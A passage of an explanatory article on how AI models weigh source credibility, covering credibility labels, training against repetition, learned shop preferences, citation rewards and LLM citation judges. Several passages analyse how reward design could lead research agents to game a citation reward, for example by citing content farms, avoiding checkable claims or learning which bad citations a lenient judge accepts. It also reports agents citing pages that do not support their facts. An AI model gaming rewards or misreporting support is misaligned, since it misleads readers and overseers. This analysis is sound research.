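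In its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI promises people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. An update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026), which could matter when a user asks for a summary of what a retracted paper "proved". Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe tests of how well models follow the *Model Spec*. A model could follow every rule about honesty and still misjudge how much weight to give a citation count, so a developer would also need data on whether the model's credibility judgments turned out to be right.

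### Attaching a credibility label

Another approach is to rate each document's credibility in advance and give the model the ratings. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) labelled documents as high, medium or low credibility and found that models made little use of the labels unless they were trained to. They then built about 15,000 training examples from existing question-answering datasets. For each example, they gave GPT-3.5 the question, the labelled documents and the correct answer, and had it write an explanation that referred to the labels. They trained smaller models to produce these explanations.

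One test used multiple-choice questions about the news, with a mix of real articles and fake ones written by language models. Each question had four options, so guessing would get 25% right. Mistral 7B got 20%, which suggests that the fake articles misled it. Adding labels raised its score to 32%, and the trained version of Mistral reached 61%. But labels without training lowered the score of the largest open model, Llama 2 70B, from 43% to 28%.

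The labels in this test were always right, because the researchers knew which articles were fake and labelled them "low". So the test shows that a model can learn to follow good labels, which is easier than judging credibility. A model with this training might be easier to fool than an untrained one if someone labelled a fake article "high".

Producing good labels is the hard part. Pan and colleagues scored each document's relevance and its source's reliability from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and took off a point of relevance for each set period since publication:

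credibility = the lower of (relevance − points lost for age, but at least 1) and (source reliability)

If the period is three years, the hospital's 2019 paper, now seven years old, loses two points and gets a "low" label, however relevant it is and however good its journal. The three-week-old preprint loses nothing. Other researchers have had seven years to find mistakes in the 2019 paper, so this rule suits research less well than news, where old articles are often out of date. The formula also mixes relevance with reliability, so a "low" label could mean that a paper is false or just that it is about something else.

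A later paper, *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), estimates a document's credibility without human labels by measuring how well it agrees with the other documents, on the theory that credible documents tend to agree with each other. It then either gives the model these estimates or uses them to adjust the model's attention to each document. The method should work well when errors are independent, but it looks much riskier when documents copy each other. A dozen news stories based on one press release would agree closely, and so would a set of pages planted by one seller.

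### Training against repetition

Schuster and colleagues, who found that models give copied text too much weight, also tried to train this out of Gemma 3 4B, in four steps:

1. They kept the original model unchanged as a "teacher" and added a small set of trainable parameters to a copy, the "student".
2. They wrote pairs of prompts. One prompt had two conflicting tables, and the other had the same two tables with one of them repeated.
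3. They trained the student to answer the repeated version as the teacher had answered the version without repetition. This counted for 80% of the training objective. The other 20% was for still agreeing with the teacher when nothing was repeated.
4. They trained for another 200 steps on only the second goal, to preserve the original preferences.

The training used facts about 12 fictional people, places and other things, attributed to newspapers and private individuals. The tests used facts about 361 others, attributed to governments and social media accounts, and added an instruction to consider credibility.

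| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of repeating a claim that has no source | 45.9 points | 9.55 points |
| Preference for a government over no source | 29.6 points | 21.5 points |
| Effect of repeating a claim from social media | 33.2 points | 7.2 points |
| Preference for a government over social media | 3.4 points | 9.1 points |

In the comparison with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2% and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference. The training also carried over to kinds of source the student hadn't seen, so the student learned more than a rule about newspapers.

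But this training only teaches the student to apply the teacher's preferences consistently, and nobody had checked whether those preferences were right. The preference for governments over social media rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points, but because the facts were fictional, there is no way to tell which figure is closer to the right amount. In every training pair, the student was supposed to ignore the extra table, so it might also learn to ignore results from a second hospital that had tested the method independently. A developer could guard against this by adding cases in which the second source provides new evidence.

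Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the duplicates would have worked in their experiment. In a real search, the copies are rarely identical, and software that removes them needs to take the source into account.

### How training for good choices creates favourites

Training can also produce a source preference that nobody intended. Song and colleagues showed this by inventing three pairs of online shops, with names such as Kelto and Varnis, and training three small models to choose between products. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer the better of two responses. The better response was always the one recommending the product that met more of the user's requirements. The researchers varied only how often that product came from one shop.

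In one experiment, researchers trained models on 5,000 pairs, then tested them on products that met the requirements equally well. They repeated the experiment with Amazon and three of its competitors.

| How often the better product came from the shop | Invented shop chosen | Amazon chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | About 50% | 54–63% |
| 50% of pairs | 49–51% | 50–52% |
| 80% of pairs | 70–75% | 78–83% |
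| 20% of pairs | 25–29% | 18–25% |

The models learned to favour or avoid a shop even though training only rewarded choosing the better product. Training on papers could have the same effect. If 80% of the sound papers in a training set came from famous journals, a model could learn to rely on the journal, even when it had enough information to judge the method.

Balancing the training data removed the existing preference for Amazon. But a model trained on balanced data also learns that the source has a likelihood ratio of 1, which is right only if the developer wants it to judge by content alone. If the source does carry information, balancing produces the model that scores 0.25 in the first table. To get a score of 0.21, a developer would have to keep the association at its true strength in the training data and train the model to give probabilities. No one yet knows that strength for most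 journals, and these experiments covered only shopping.

### When training rewards citations

Developers increasingly train research agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to do whatever earned a high one. Good citations seem an obvious thing to reward. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses this formula for the citation part of its reward:

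citation reward = 0.6 × support + 0.4 × format

Support is an F1 score, which combines two rates so that a model must do well on both to score highly. Another model reads each cited claim with a snippet of the source and decides whether the snippet supports the claim. It isn't told to judge the quality of the source. An agent that cited UC San Diego's press release for the figure "153 times more" would score well, because the press release contains that figure. An agent that cited the original paper for the correct number could score worse if the snippet left out the relevant table. Training on this reward favours sources that state claims simply, which content farms are good at doing. An answer with full marks for format would get 0.4 even if its sources supported none of its claims.

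Agents often fail even this limited check. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. Software matched each sentence to its sources and fetched the pages. It then checked whether each link worked, and a model judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. These are the results for eight of the models:

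| Model | Link worked | Page was relevant | Page supported the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| OSS-120B | 84% | 69% | 24% |

Nearly all of these reports would reassure a reader who clicks a few links to check that they lead somewhere sensible. Finding the unsupported facts requires reading the linked pages carefully.

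The team also varied how many times two of the models could use their tools. With a limit of two uses, the pages supported about 80% of the facts for both models. With a limit of 150, this fell to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 17% for GPT-5.4. Onweller and colleagues report an average drop of about 42%, but this figure is in percentage points. Relative to its starting level, the supported share fell by 28% for Claude and 79% for GPT-5.4, an average of 53%.

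The researchers think the models were overloaded with information. The way the researchers matched sentences to sources could also have contributed. They applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and they required each source to support the sentence on its own. A sentence that correctly combined facts from two papers could therefore be marked as unsupported by both, and an agent that reads more papers probably writes more such sentences.

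### Who checks the checker

The judge's errors may also partly explain the low scores. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight models as judges of citations. They started from a long report on 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes, and altered about 60% of its claims, for example by changing a date or swapping cause and effect. Six models proposed verdicts for the answer key. A person reviewed all 1,248 and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed.

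The judges caught altered claims well, rejecting about 86% of the subtlest changes and nearly all of the plain contradictions. Their main mistake was rejecting good citations. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected 18% of the good citations when judging whether a source supported the facts, and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%. An agent with perfect citations would have scored between 53% and 82%, depending on the judge. If the judge in *Cited but Not Verified* was equally strict, some of the models in that study were considerably better than they looked. But strictness alone wouldn't explain why scores fell with deeper search, since the judge applied the same standard throughout.

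In training, the judge's strictness affects what a model learns. Suppose an agent gains a point for each citation the judge accepts and loses one for each it rejects. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, a good citation earns 0.63 points on average. With GPT-OSS-120B it earns 0.06, so the agent would do almost as well by making vague statements that need no citation. If the judge is too lenient, the agent learns which bad citations will be accepted. Leung and colleagues point out that judges with similar overall scores can differ greatly in whether they tend to reject good citations or accept bad ones.

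A more expensive judge wasn't reliably better. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but on factual support the differences in overall score were within the margin of error. GPT-5-mini came first on relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 on factual support. These were the only two of the eight models that had helped propose the correct verdicts, which may have given them an advantage. On the disputed factual-support verdicts, which a person had settled, GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than Claude. The test used a single report, so the rankings could easily change with another.

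Leung and colleagues suggest combining several judges to reduce the noise. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a majority vote doesn't solve the problem without human-checked verdicts. Leung and colleagues' own results support that argument, because all eight judges accepted fewer sources as relevant than the human reviewer did. A vote among them would probably have been too strict.

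Developers could also reward agents for using good sources. The judge Anthropic used for its research agents scored them on accuracy, completeness and whether they had used primary sources. Rewarding source quality would help discourage agents from citing content farms. But an agent will learn to cite famous names if its judge relies mainly on them to recognise quality.

A safer reward would depend on whether the claim turned out to be true. The Brier score is suitable because a model can't improve its expected score by overstating its confidence. In the first example, the best forecast after a good signal is 70%, so training would push both the cautious model and the overtrusting one towards 70%.

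### Outcomes that a model hasn't seen

Training and testing need claims whose outcomes are known, and there aren't many. Social science has several hundred replications. SCORE also produced reruns and reanalyses, Retraction Watch has its database, and package registries keep records of malware they have removed. Each source records a different outcome, so an agent trained on reruns would learn to predict rerun outcomes, not replication outcomes. Retractions provide examples of bad papers but not of good ones.

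These numbers are large enough to catch serious mistakes but not small ones. If a signal is as weak as SCORE's median indicator, about 30 claims should be enough to expose a model that answers 95% and 5%. With that many claims, the model's expected loss compared with always answering 50% would be twice the standard error (the typical size of chance variation). By the same standard, showing that a model uses the signal correctly, and so does slightly better than always answering 50%, would take about 2,500 claims, far more than the 274 SCORE replicated.

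Models may also have been trained on the answers. SCORE's main results have been public since April 2026, so they could be in any later training data. A model that had memorized one outcome in five and answered 50% for the rest would score 0.20, the level below which the Center for Open Science would start to consider automated forecasts viable. Memorization can also distort paired tests. A model that had memorized that a finding failed to replicate would give the same forecast when the journal's name changed, so it would appear unbiased.

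Invented material, such as fictional people or shops, avoids this. It works well for measuring how much a cue changes a model's judgment, but it can't show how much the cue should change it. For that, a tester needs real outcomes that nobody has published yet, as in the first round of the replication forecasting competition. The tester also has to keep an agent with web access from looking up the result.

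The hospital can collect its own outcomes. Each time its agent recommends a method, the team can ask it for the probability that the method will beat the current one on blood-test values that the team has hidden. The team should record the answer before running the test. These results can't have been in any model's training data, because the patient records are private. After about 30 such tests, the team would know whether the agent is badly overconfident about methods like the ones it uses. The team could also ask some of the questions twice, once with the journal's name and web address and once without, to see how much those details change the forecast.
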